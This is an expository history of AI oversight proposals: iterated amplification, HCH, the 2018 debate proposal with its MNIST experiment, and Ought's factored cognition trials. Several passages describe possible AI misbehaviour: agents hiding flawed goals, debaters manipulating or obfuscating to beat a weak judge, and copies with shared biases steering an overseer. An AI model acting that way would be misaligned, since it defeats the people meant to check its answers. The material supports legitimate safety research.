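Complexity theorists had studied competing provers since about 1990, in what they called refereed games. *Short Quantum Games* describes a "yes-prover" who argues that the verifier should accept the statement, a "no-prover" who argues that the verifier should reject it, and the verifier, who acts as referee. Which problems such a game can decide depends on who sees the messages. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) credits Chandra and Stockmeyer with showing that games in which both provers see everything can decide any problem in PSPACE.

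If the referee can question each prover privately over many rounds, refereed games can settle every problem in EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time, which contains PSPACE and probably more. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) attributes this result to Feige and Kilian, and notes that Koller and Megiddo's work implied that the games cannot go beyond EXP. Provers who cooperate but cannot communicate with each other can prove even more, up to the class NEXP.

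### What the theorems assume

These results all assume a verifier that follows its instructions exactly. The verifier can be unlucky with its coin flips, but it never makes an arithmetic mistake or misreads a message. A person who makes the same mistake every time would break the guarantee. Suppose the judge in the million-step dispute always accepts one particular kind of false step. The claimant can then present a computation that is correct except for a single step of that kind. An honest challenger will lead the judge to that step, and the judge will accept it. Repeating the game protects against unlucky coin flips, but here it would give the same result each time.

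The theorems also assume that the claim is stated formally. The players must agree on what counts as a legal step of the computation, or on exactly which polynomial they are adding up. In the baker's case, the claim would be "this lease is safe to sign" rather than "this computation ends in yes", and the parties might disagree about what "safe" means as well as about the lease. Splitting such a claim into smaller ones does not guarantee that the smallest ones will have definite answers.

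Finally, the provers have unlimited computing power. With a single prover, this strengthens soundness, because the verifier is protected against any liar, but completeness may require an honest prover to do an enormous amount of computation. To justify a total over 100 variables directly, the prover would have to add up the 10³⁰ values that the verifier avoided adding.

For some problems, the prover needs only the ability it claims to have. Babai described how to check a program that is supposed to calculate permanents, which are sums of products taken from a square grid of numbers. The program plays Merlin, and a correct program can answer all of Arthur's questions because each one is another permanent to calculate. Later work further reduced the computation required of the prover. According to *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025), the GKR protocol of 2008 lets both prover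 and verifier work in polynomial time, so a server can prove it has carried out a computation correctly.

In a game between two provers, both soundness and completeness depend on the provers' ability. In the million-step dispute, a challenger who cannot tell which half contains a false step has to guess in each of the 20 rounds. If the computation contains only one false step, the challenger will find it about once in a million games.

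## Amplification as an organisation of copies, 2014–2018

In an interactive proof, the verifier stays weak, and the rules of the exchange protect it from a stronger party. Amplification is meant to strengthen the human judge by giving her assistants. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote both 2018 proposals, worked towards amplification over four years, starting with one person rating one machine.

### Acting on approval

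In 2014 Christiano contrasted two ways to design an AI agent. A goal-directed agent chooses the action it expects to bring about a given outcome. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. Christiano called the overseer Hugh and the agent Arthur.

He expected approval-directed agents to fail more gently than goal-directed ones. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem from its users, but if Hugh is apathetic and rates Arthur's proposals superficially, Arthur only does sloppy work, which somebody will soon notice. Hugh can also approve changes to Arthur's design, so early mistakes need not be permanent.

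Even so, Hugh's ratings have to reflect how bad each mistake would be. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing under the car, and believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh would rate the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives onto the bridge. If Hugh would instead rate an unnecessary detour 0.995, Arthur takes the detour.

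The main limitation is Hugh's ability as overseer. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them, so he will not carry out a brilliant plan that Hugh cannot appreciate. In December 2014 Christiano suggested letting Hugh consult Arthur while rating Arthur's proposals. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly stronger one, which can help to oversee one stronger still. Developers would ask Hugh for a real rating only some of the time, and train a model on his answers to predict the rest.

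### A person who can consult herself

Christiano defined the ideal form of this arrangement in January 2016, in a post he later republished as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). In HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as he would if he had the same machine. He can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

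Let H(Q, M) be the answer the human gives to question Q with access to machine M. Then M is HCH if M(Q) = H(Q, M) for every Q. Christiano considered this the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he thought it had plenty of problems.

Suppose, in a finite version, that the baker has fifteen minutes to decide whether her eighty-page lease is safe, and can put ten subquestions to copies of herself. Each copy also has fifteen minutes and ten subquestions, down to the fifth level below the baker, where the copies must answer unaided. The tree contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111 people, who work for about 27,800 hours in total. One person working around the clock would need more than three years to do the same work. If all the copies on a level work at once, the baker has her answer after about 90 minutes, because there are six levels,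 including her own, and each takes fifteen minutes.

People disagree about how much such a tree could achieve. Under the post, a commenter called cousin_it asked what is the hardest problem people could solve with ten levels, ten queries per person and a day each. That is more than a billion days of work, or about three million years. Christiano guessed that the tree might start without calculus and reach general relativity, but said that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The commenter objected that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. Anything that takes a person weeks to understand would have to be divided among many copies and passed on in messages.

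*Paul's research agenda FAQ* contains an argument for the optimistic view. Suppose someone with an IQ of 180, knowing only arithmetic, could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years. Suppose also that a person 20 points lower needs 100 years to make the progress that the smarter person makes in one. After three such steps, a person with an IQ of 120 could prove the theorem in two billion years. Each step assumes that time can replace ability, which cousin_it doubted.

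The power of the tree also depends on how its members communicate. In weak HCH, a copy receives a question and returns an answer. In strong HCH, copies can also hold longer exchanges and use a shared record. Suppose one copy of the baker is reading the repair clause on page 61 and does not know that page 6 redefines one of its terms. In the weak version, she can pass the problem to copies below her or mention her uncertainty in her answer. In the strong version, she can also ask whoever sent the question, or find a note from the copy who read page 6. Christiano's guess about general relativity assumed a strengthened version, in which copies can send one another pointers to material instead of writing it out.

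Nobody can build HCH itself, so Christiano also defined versions that use real tools. One uses an algorithm to predict what the human would say after consulting that same system, and outputs the prediction. Another, max-HCH, uses reinforcement learning to search for the output that the human, with max-HCH's help, would rate most highly, which makes it close to the approval-directed agent of 2014. A third uses a betting market on what the human will say. None can be more capable than the algorithm or market it uses, and Christiano suspected that only max-HCH would be equally capable. He also saw a conflict between capability and safety, because a human who is more guarded about accepting advice gets less help from it.

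### A definition with several solutions

The equation M(Q) = H(Q, M) may have more than one solution. Suppose the baker answers the question about her lease by asking the machine the same question and repeating its answer. A machine that answers "yes" and one that answers "no" both fit the definition. Mathematicians call each solution a fixed point, because applying the human's procedure to that machine gives the same machine back.

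cousin_it raised this objection in a comment on the post, with more alarming examples. HCH might give a "universal answer" that brainwashes its reader into giving the same answer to whoever asked. Or it might be irrationally convinced that God exists and that it cannot communicate the proof. Each copy would then get this belief from the copies it consulted and pass it on.

Christiano agreed that HCH is uniquely defined only if the queries are well-founded, meaning that every chain of subquestions ends. He replied that if a bad solution exists, someone has to do the work of ruling it out, and that he would not count on a method "magically finding the answer".

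One remedy is for the human to ask only questions smaller than the one she received. She answers the smallest questions without help, and those answers settle the next smallest, and so on, so only one machine fits the definition. Other commenters suggested practical rules, such as passing down a count of how many times the question has been divided, and reporting back when no progress is possible. The baker's five-level tree has a single solution for the simpler reason that the copies on the lowest level have nobody to consult. A copy on one of the lower levels could still produce a persuasive falsehood that is then passed up the tree.

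### From the tree to a training loop

Christiano next looked for a way to get the benefit of the tree through training. He used "capability amplification" to mean any procedure that calls an AI system repeatedly to produce better behaviour than the system shows alone. Ideally, repeated amplification would lead from a trivial system to any level of ability. He defined an obstruction as a dividing line between weaker and stronger systems that amplification can never cross.

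Christiano pointed out in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, was a working example of a similar loop. The program's neural network suggests moves, and a slow search uses those suggestions many times to look ahead and choose a better move. Training then teaches the network to predict the search's choice, and the improved network guides the next search.

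Ajeya Cotra described the general scheme in a guest post, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. Her example is a personal assistant:

1. A human overseer trains a first assistant to imitate how she writes emails, arranges meetings and does similar tasks.
2. The overseer takes on a larger job with the help of many copies. One finds a time for the team meetings, another chooses the client's lunch and a third balances the client's budget. She combines their results.
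3. The developer trains a new assistant to reproduce quickly what the overseer and the copies produced together.
4. The overseer repeats the second step with copies of the new assistant.

The loop builds the HCH tree from the bottom up. If the overseer consults ten copies and training is perfect, the first assistant imitates one person, the second imitates a group of 11 and the third a group of 111. The sixth imitates all 111,111 people in the baker's tree, although each round involved only one person and ten copies of the previous assistant.

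Cotra listed three properties that seemed necessary, though probably not sufficient. Distillation must preserve what the overseer values and add no harmful aims. Combining several copies must be equally safe. At least some people must be able to keep improving through delegation until they can solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could.

HCH leaves out distillation. Every member of the ideal tree is an exact copy of the human, but a trained assistant only resembles the human, and its errors enter the answers that the next assistant learns from. In Go, a program that learns bad moves loses games. Amplification has no such external check because, as Christiano and colleagues explained, a good answer is defined only by how the person combines the subanswers.

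The method of distillation also matters. Christiano and colleagues trained their assistant to predict the group's answers, but suspected that in many important applications it would instead be rewarded according to the group's evaluation. A capable assistant might then find answers that the group wrongly rates highly. One reader of Cotra's post thought imitation was safe and training by reward unsafe for this kind of reason.

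### How far the scheme resembles an organisation

Christiano presented HCH as a way for one person to think further, so the HCH post does not mention firms or offices. Writers brought in organisations to explain why delegation should work. Cotra observed that chief executives with large teams produce far more in a day than they could alone, and Christiano and colleagues drew a similar argument from human organisations. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* takes the comparison furthest, arguing that if HCH can reproduce one person thinking for a long time, it can reproduce teams of such people, then corporations, and finally the intellectual work of an economy as large as the US economy.

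| Organisation | Amplification | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | The person who divides the question and combines the answers | In HCH, every subordinate can also be a manager |
| Subordinate | A copy of the assistant | All the copies have the same abilities and values |
| Memo | A subquestion with its context, and the answer to it | In the plain version, copies have no other way to communicate |
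| Budget | The number of subquestions, and the time or computing power for each | Another copy costs little more than the computing power it uses |
| Staff experience | Further training | A copy remembers nothing from one task to the next |

Copies that share errors can do worse than agree on a wrong answer. According to *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, they can manipulate the person who reads their summaries without lying or agreeing on a plan, as long as they share a bias and can influence her. The baker's accountant and solicitor may both be biased, but probably not in the same direction.

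Because labour is plentiful, the scheme can duplicate work on a scale that a company could not afford. Vaniver, a commenter on the HCH post, imagined a tree of people trying to prove a mathematical conjecture, in which different branches might prove the same minor result thousands of times.

The copies' lack of memory is a more serious handicap. An employee who has read fifty leases knows which clauses tend to cause trouble, while a copy knows only what it learned in training and what its subquestion contains. If the people in HCH did not know calculus, each would have to start from scratch unless they could keep shared records. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* suggests that such records would let them design a rocket, with each person working much like an ant in a colony.

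Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that a group of this kind could be both powerful and safe. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he could not see how a large number of "little not-so-bright agents" would reach a deep understanding together. He suspected that they would in effect be running the code of a general AI that none of them understood. The same objection applies to the ant colony analogy, because a colony works without any ant knowing what the colony is doing.

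Christiano replied that he wanted to build weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat the process. He said his argument for safety was not that a system built from safe parts must be safe. He had also challenged Yudkowsky to name a bottleneck that such a system could not get past. Critics also pressed the comparison with bureaucracies and their failures.

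A more basic difference is that no organisation remains once training ends. Christiano and colleagues expected the finished assistant to answer in its own way, perhaps treating the problem as a whole, without needing to follow the group's steps. The comparison with a firm therefore describes how the scheme produces training answers, not how the finished assistant thinks.

### Learning without the answers

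In October 2018 Christiano and colleagues reported the first experiments with the loop. They tested whether an assistant could learn from its own amplified answers, even though these are nonsense at first and change throughout training. They chose five tasks with known answers, hid the answers from the assistant, and used a short program in place of the human.

| Task | Question | How the program divided it | Calls to the program |
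|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after the same reshuffle is repeated k times? | Find its place after half the repetitions, then start from there for the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable that is defined through other variables? | Evaluate the two variables in its definition, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all binary strings that fit a pattern? | Set the first free digit to 0, then to 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
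| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of linked points that contains a given point? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many one-way links separate two points? | Find the first point on the route, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |

Suppose the question in the first task is where item 5 ends up after 40 reshuffles. The program asks the assistant where item 5 is after 20. If the answer is position 12, the program asks where an item in position 12 will be after 20 more reshuffles, and returns that answer. Without a trained assistant, the program would have to divide each question about 20 reshuffles into questions about 10, and keep dividing until it had looked up 40 single moves. A trained assistant answers the questions about 20 directly, and then learns to answer the question about 40 directly.

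Four processes ran at the same time. In the first, the program answered sample questions with the assistant's help, while the researchers recorded its subquestions and final answers. In the second, a model learned from those records to imitate the program, which would save much labour if the program were a person. In the third, that model worked with the assistant to answer many more questions. In the fourth, the assistant learned to give the resulting answers directly.

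At first the assistant answered at random. It first learned the questions that the program could answer alone, which made it useful for slightly harder ones, and so on. The researchers increased the size of the problems from 8 elements to 64, moving up whenever the assistant predicted at least 85 per cent of its training answers correctly. Errors tended to accumulate. If a question depends on two subanswers and each is right 95 per cent of the time, both are right only about 90 per cent of the time. In the permutation task, the group answered questions at a given depth slightly less accurately than the assistant answered questions one level shallower.

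Amplification was compared with supervised learning, which trains the same kind of model on the correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, although it used about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while the program supplied 6,000 to 24,000 decompositions per task. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) states the aim as matching supervised learning with less information, and the method came close on these tasks.

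The shortest-path task also bears on the fixed-point objection, because its subquestions do not always get smaller. To find the first point on a route, the program asks the assistant that same question. It then gets a second candidate, either by asking again or by picking a random neighbour of the starting point. If both candidates are really neighbours, it asks the assistant for distances and keeps the one that seems closer to the destination. The assistant still learned the task, so subquestions do not always have to get smaller in practice. But the program could check each link against the true network, while a person reading a persuasive answer about a lease may have no comparable check.

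These experiments favoured the method in other ways too. The program always received the correct answer when it asked for a basic fact, such as where a single reshuffle moves an item. The assistant also had access to all the facts of the problem, while the program saw only what it asked about. In the firm analogy, each subordinate had the whole file and the manager had only their replies. The experiments therefore did not test whether subordinates who each see a few pages can jointly understand a long document.

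OpenAI's experiments also did not test whether people can divide hard questions well. OpenAI said the method assumes that a person can split a task into clear parts and can perform very small tasks. If the task is securing a computer network, the parts might be attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two could interact. A very small task might be deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

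The program met both assumptions because the researchers wrote its rules for each task. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their results "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". A programmer knows in advance that 40 reshuffles can be split into two sets of 20, but the baker has no such rule for dividing her lease.

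## The debate proposal of 2018

Amplification needs someone who knows how to divide a question. In debate, two AI systems choose which part of the question to examine, and the judge only has to decide which did better. Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better, and published it in May 2018, five months before the first amplification experiments.

### The game and its central claim

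The simplest version has two agents, Alice and Bob, and a human judge:

1. Alice and Bob both see the question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and decides who won.
5. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge also needs instructions, for example to choose the agent that "said the most useful true thing". The agents improve through self-play, competing against copies of themselves as AlphaGo Zero did. People would not have time to judge every training debate, so a second model can learn to predict their verdicts. After training, an agent can state its answer without a debate.

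The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, an agent that lies will usually lose to one that exposes the lie, and training will favour honesty. Irving and colleagues hoped that both agents would then tell the truth as convincingly as possible in every Nash equilibrium, where neither agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. They also hoped for two things that do not follow from the claim about lying alone: that training would find such an equilibrium, and that the resulting agents would be about as capable as agents trained without any safety measures.

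### Why one line of argument can be enough

Suppose a judge asks two agents, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns. It should not stop as soon as the judge feels sure, because she may have felt sure about Bali before anyone mentioned the passport.

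A full comparison would also cover beaches, seasons and every other destination. With ten possible statements at each turn, six turns could produce a million different debates, and the judge hears only one. She can still learn from it because each agent has chosen its strongest move. If Bob's best objection to Alaska fails, his weaker ones would have failed too. Similarly, an amateur who watches two professionals play Go cannot evaluate their moves, but can see who won and infer that the winner is probably the better player. But if both agents argue carelessly, the judge learns little about the arguments they left out.

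This way of judging differs from ordinary conversation, where a person might sensibly change her mind. If Alice responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she should lose even if Hawaii were the best of the three, because Bali was enough to rebut her original answer, Alaska. In training, this rule gives an agent a reason to find the best answer before the debate begins.

### From P to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues studied how much short debates could settle in theory by replacing the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time and putting no limit on the agents' computing power. Each additional statement lets the same kind of judge settle harder questions.

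| Statements before the verdict | What the judge can settle | Complexity class | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Questions the program can answer alone | P | Supervised learning |
| One | Is there an x that the program accepts? | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| Two | Is there an x that the program accepts whatever the reply y? | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | Is there a move such that for every reply there is a move, and so on? | PSPACE | Longer games |

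For an example with two statements, suppose the baker wants to know whether some wording of the repair clause would keep her costs below £5,000, whatever happens to the building. Alice proposes a wording, Bob describes some damage, and the judge calculates the bill. Alice can be sure of winning only if her wording keeps the bill below £5,000 for any damage Bob could describe.

The debate theorem covers the last row. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that perfect play in a polynomial-length debate gives the correct answer. The proof is short because the 1981 work on alternation had already shown how to turn every question in PSPACE into one about moves and replies, ending in a condition that is quick to check. Alice chooses the moves, Bob chooses the replies, and the judge checks the condition. Alice can force a win if the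 answer is yes, and Bob can if it is no.

The theorem allows the designer to pick a judge that suits the problem, but a developer who relies on human judges can only train and instruct them.

### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrated the theorem with the problem of counting the primes up to some limit. Checking whether one number is prime is easy, but there may be far too many numbers to check.

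Suppose Alice claims that there are 19 primes from 0 to 63, when there are 18. She must say how many are in each half of the range, and her two counts must add up to 19. At least one count must be false, so Bob challenges a false one. Alice then divides that half in the same way.

| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
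| 0–63 | 19 | 18 | 11 and 8 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 7 | 4 and 4 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 3 | 2 and 2 | 48–55 |
| 48–55 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 48–51 |
| 48–51 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 48–49 |
| 48–49 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 49 |

After six challenges, Alice has to claim that 49 is prime. The judge finds that it is 7 × 7, and Bob wins. The judge has done six additions and checked one number. If Alice had given the true total, she could have given true counts at every step, and Bob would have had no winning challenge.

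There are about 10³⁰ numbers of up to 100 binary digits, but 100 challenges are enough to reach a single one. The agents have to do much more work than the judge. Bob must know which of Alice's counts is false, and the best method Irving and colleagues cited for computing such a count would take roughly a thousand trillion steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras later described this burden on the honest agent as a limit of the original proposal, and designed protocols that reduce it, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023).

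Irving and colleagues called these arguments "analogies only" because they did not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They concluded only that a judge's limited ability need not, in theory, limit what debate can teach a system, and even this assumes a judge who makes no mistakes.

### The MNIST experiment

Language models in 2018 could not hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge saw only the few pixels they revealed. This arrangement, called information asymmetry, lets debaters who know more than the judge stand in for debaters who think better than the judge.

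The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from randomly chosen non-black pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time with six random pixels and 48.2 per cent with four. In the debate, an honest agent argued for the correct digit and a liar for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing non-black pixels. They could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. A search program picked each move by trying out 10,000 continuations against the judge, and neither agent was trained.

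In the main version, the liar had to name a wrong digit in advance, and it won if the judge's network scored that digit above the correct one. The researchers played a game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if it won any of them. In a second version, the liar did not have to name a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one.

| Pixels | Who moved first | Honest agent's wins, liar uncommitted | Honest agent's wins, liar committed |
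|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest agent | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest agent | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

A liar that can adapt its answer to the pixels already shown is much harder to beat than one that must commit to an answer in advance, which supports the rule against switching answers from Alaska to Hawaii.

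The honest agent also did better when it moved second. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, found a similar advantage in a mathematical model inspired by the MNIST game. In their model, debaters reveal facts they cannot fake, and the debate reaches the truth if each debater can reveal every fact the answer depends on. The danger in the baker's lease comes from pages 6 and 61 together. The honest debater can show both if each debater may show two pages, but if each may show only one, a dishonest opponent can show a harmless page and the judge will not see the danger.

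Most of the successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9. The judge was especially likely to accept a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues thought this was probably because the agents could reveal only non-black pixels. The easiest way to prove that a digit is not an 8 is to show a black spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rules did not allow this.

The experiment provides little evidence about human judges. The network read no arguments and had no prior opinion about the digit, so nobody could flatter or confuse it. Irving and colleagues wrote that such judges represent humans only metaphorically. The game also met the main condition of the economists' disclosure models, since neither side could forge evidence.

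Another weakness is that the experiment compared debate with random pixels, not with pixels chosen by a single adviser, a setup researchers call consultancy. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* improved the experiment and added this comparison. The judge saw 4 of an image's 36 cells, and the main measure was how often the adviser's or first debater's answer was correct. With a judge trained on random cells, as in 2018, the strongest debaters beat the strongest adviser by 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points on six sets of images. But averaging the judge's verdicts over random selections of cells did almost as well as debate. When the judge was trained on cells the agents chose, debate had no meaningful advantage over consultancy.

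These results suggest that the opponent mostly stopped the adviser from exploiting the judge's errors. That is useful, but the PSPACE theorem describes a different benefit, in which an opponent lets a judge settle questions it could not settle alone. Richer tasks might still show this second benefit, because a few pixels leave little room for arguments that could save a judge work.

OpenAI also built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs. Two people saw the photograph and argued in ordinary language before a human judge who could not see it. Each could reveal one pixel to the judge and could lie about everything else. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice points to the cat's green eye and Bob says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above or below the spot. If they end up disagreeing about the colour of one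 pixel, Alice can reveal it. These games were informal and came before formal trials with people. The honest player tended to win them, even though the researchers usually limited how fast the judge could ask questions, to give the liar time to invent details.

### How debate differs from a trial

Irving and colleagues compared their agents to expert witnesses trying to convince a jury, and thought that knowing when legal arguments lead to the truth would help in designing debates. Their debate format also differs from a trial in two ways.

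The first change is that neither agent has to defend a falsehood. Alice and Bob may both say that the baker's lease is unsafe and compete to explain why. Irving and colleagues welcomed this because they did not want to train an agent specifically to fool the judge.

Letting the agents agree can cause a different problem under some scoring rules. In one version of the game in *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, two agents that named the same digit both scored zero whatever they revealed, so neither had a reason to show useful cells. When the judge could not see which digits they had named, its accuracy was about 58 per cent, no better than with random cells. In the 2018 proposal, the judge still picks a winner when the answers match, so the agents still have a reason to argue.

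The other change is that an agent can win by refuting a single point. A claimant in court may lose one of five pieces of evidence and still win the case. In debate, if Bob makes five points and Alice shows that one is false, Alice should win. Without this rule, the agents would have to answer every point, so the debate would branch again and the judge could not follow a single line of argument. Judges may find the rule unnatural. If Alice refutes Bob's weakest point, the judge may still be moved by his most emotional one.

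The rule also works poorly when a case rests on several pieces of weak evidence, any of which might be wrong. Irving and colleagues suggested that agents state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the agent had overstated its confidence. They acknowledged that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

Many experiments brought back assigned sides, starting with the MNIST game itself. Irving and colleagues did this for a practical reason. If an honest agent beats every liar, a fully trained agent should be honest, and human debaters might tell the truth out of habit, so a fair test needs someone who has to lie. But an experiment with assigned sides cannot show which side an agent would choose. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added "open debate", in which one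 debater argues for the answer that the same model would give unaided. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a test in which a critic may agree with the first debater's solution, which is closer to the original proposal.

### The equivalence with amplification

Amplification can count primes too. The person asks one copy of the assistant to count the primes in the lower half of the range and another to count those in the upper half, then adds the answers. Each copy splits its half the same way, until the copies at the bottom each check one number. Debate follows a single path through this tree of questions, down to a number that the agents disagree about.

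Irving and colleagues called debate and amplification approximately equivalent because they match two definitions of PSPACE. Debate corresponds to adversarial games of polynomial length, and amplification to recursion of polynomial depth, which limits how many levels of subquestions a question can lead to. In amplification, one model answers questions, roughly as a debater does, a second asks subquestions, and a third combines the answers, roughly as the judge does. The model that asks subquestions resembles a debater less closely, because it learns to imitate a person's questions, while a debater learns to find whatever will defeat its opponent.

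Debate may therefore have an advantage when good subquestions are hard to think of. If Bob can find the problem on page 6 himself, nobody has to suggest that the baker look there. Debate can also be shorter. If the judge can compare any two holidays, a debate needs only two statements, because Bob wins whenever he can name a better place than Alice's. Amplification would need ten levels of questions to compare 1,024 destinations, as in a knockout tournament. The advantage disappears if the developer trains the questioning model to compete against the answering model.

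Debate and amplification also make similar assumptions about people. Debate works only if telling a lie is harder than refuting it, and ordinary amplification works only if telling a lie is harder than exposing it through a person's questions.

Irving and colleagues said that the equivalence was far from exact. In debate, an agent learns from the result of a whole game, usually through reinforcement learning, while the simplest forms of amplification give feedback on every step and use supervised learning. The theoretical match also depends on limiting the depth of the tree. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* proves that amplification based on weak HCH, where copies exchange only questions and answers, can reach the larger class EXP. HCH has no built-in depth limit, so this result does not contradict the 2018 one.

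### Worries about the judge, the questions and the training

Irving and colleagues described many ways debate could fail. They worried that people would believe whatever they wanted to hear, since psychologists had documented belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by one's prior beliefs instead of its logic. They were also unsure whether people could follow the arguments. In a dispute over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, the agents might narrow their disagreement to one inference full of terms the judge has never seen. The judge may be able to check the logic without understanding the terms, but she may miss a hidden flaw. A debate of 100 statements would be harder still if she could keep only three in mind at a time.

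Some questions may be too hard for any debate to settle. The judge should then reward an agent for admitting ignorance, but only if the agent can show that its ignorance is justified. Otherwise agents could win every debate by saying that nobody can know the answer. Irving and colleagues considered honest ignorance acceptable but thought that successful lies could be disastrous.

Debate also has difficulty with questions that involve chance. Suppose Alice has to produce a typical result of 20 fair coin tosses and reports 20 heads. The whole sequence has a probability of about one in a million, but no single toss is suspicious, so Bob cannot find a false step by repeatedly halving the sequence. Here he can point to the total number of heads. Irving and colleagues doubted that a complicated simulation would always have such a revealing statistic, and left the problem open.

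Training might also fail to reach the honest equilibrium. Both agents could learn to be honest and then, with no lies to answer, forget how to expose them, so an agent that started lying again would win for a while. The agents also need to be about equally strong, because a much stronger agent could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Self-play helps by using the same model on both sides. Even so, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how a dishonest debater can split an easy problem into subproblems so hard that an equally able opponent cannot locate the flaw.

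Irving and colleagues admitted that training AI systems to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous, because a system might learn to manipulate the judge. They proposed keeping statements short and letting an opponent win by pointing out attempted manipulation. They considered rewarding both agents when both were honest, but nobody could define honesty well enough to reward it, and the agents could earn the reward by agreeing on the same lie. They expected researchers to learn a great deal about the judge's role from debates between people, without waiting for better language models.

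## Factored cognition with people and the dispute over bureaucracies, 2018–2022

Experiments with people could test amplification as well as debate. The first amplification experiments, by Christiano and colleagues, left open whether people can split questions that nobody has written rules for. By July 2018, Ought, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, was building software to test whether people could answer difficult questions by dividing the thinking among workers who each do a small piece without knowing the overall purpose. Researchers call this hypothesis factored cognition.

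The hypothesis goes further than ordinary division of labour, as Goldhaber and Evans explain in *Solving math problems by relay*. People who build different parts of an electric car usually know they are building a car, whereas a worker in factored cognition might solve an equation without knowing that it comes from a physics problem. A commenter on their post explained that the pieces must be short because a developer can record many examples of what a person does in ten minutes, but hardly any of what a person does in ten years. If ten-minute pieces cannot add up to long and difficult work, developers will have a strong incentive to build AI systems in some other, perhaps less safe, way.

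### Recursive questions in Mosaic

Ought's main tool was Mosaic, a web application in which each worker saw one question at a time in a separate workspace. The worker could answer the question or write subquestions for other people, whose answers appeared in the same workspace. Suppose the question was why a magazine writer mentions a storm. One worker might ask what the paragraph about the storm says and what point the writer makes just before it. Two others would each read one paragraph and reply, and whoever picked up the original question could use their replies to answer it.

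In Ought's early trials, a single person did every step. This meant the trials could not show the effect of isolation, because someone who writes a subquestion remembers the reason for it when answering it. In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions online, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In six sessions, participants worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. All but the last session had time limits, generally 90 seconds per workspace.

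Ought estimated that a question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way. Each session lasted an hour, so the groups finished only a few of the questions they attempted.

The conditions explain some of the delay. The 90-second limit made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how much they could read and write, such as 400 characters in and out of each workspace. Participants had no settled rules about matters such as whether to hand back time they could not use well. Ought had planned for a human manager to assign the work, but found this harder than expected and wrote a scheduling program instead.

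Ought tentatively thought that factored cognition "seems neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the same participants could learn to answer SAT questions reliably with more practice and more time. That would still be a modest success, because one person can read an SAT passage in a few minutes. These questions could test whether a group can answer by dividing up the work, but not whether doing so lets the group do more than one person can.

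To save time, Ought also added "oracles", participants who could see all the background material and answered the subquestions that seemed least informative. This let a group concentrate on the doubtful steps, but a session with oracles no longer measures how much work the whole question would take.

### A relay of ten-minute programmers

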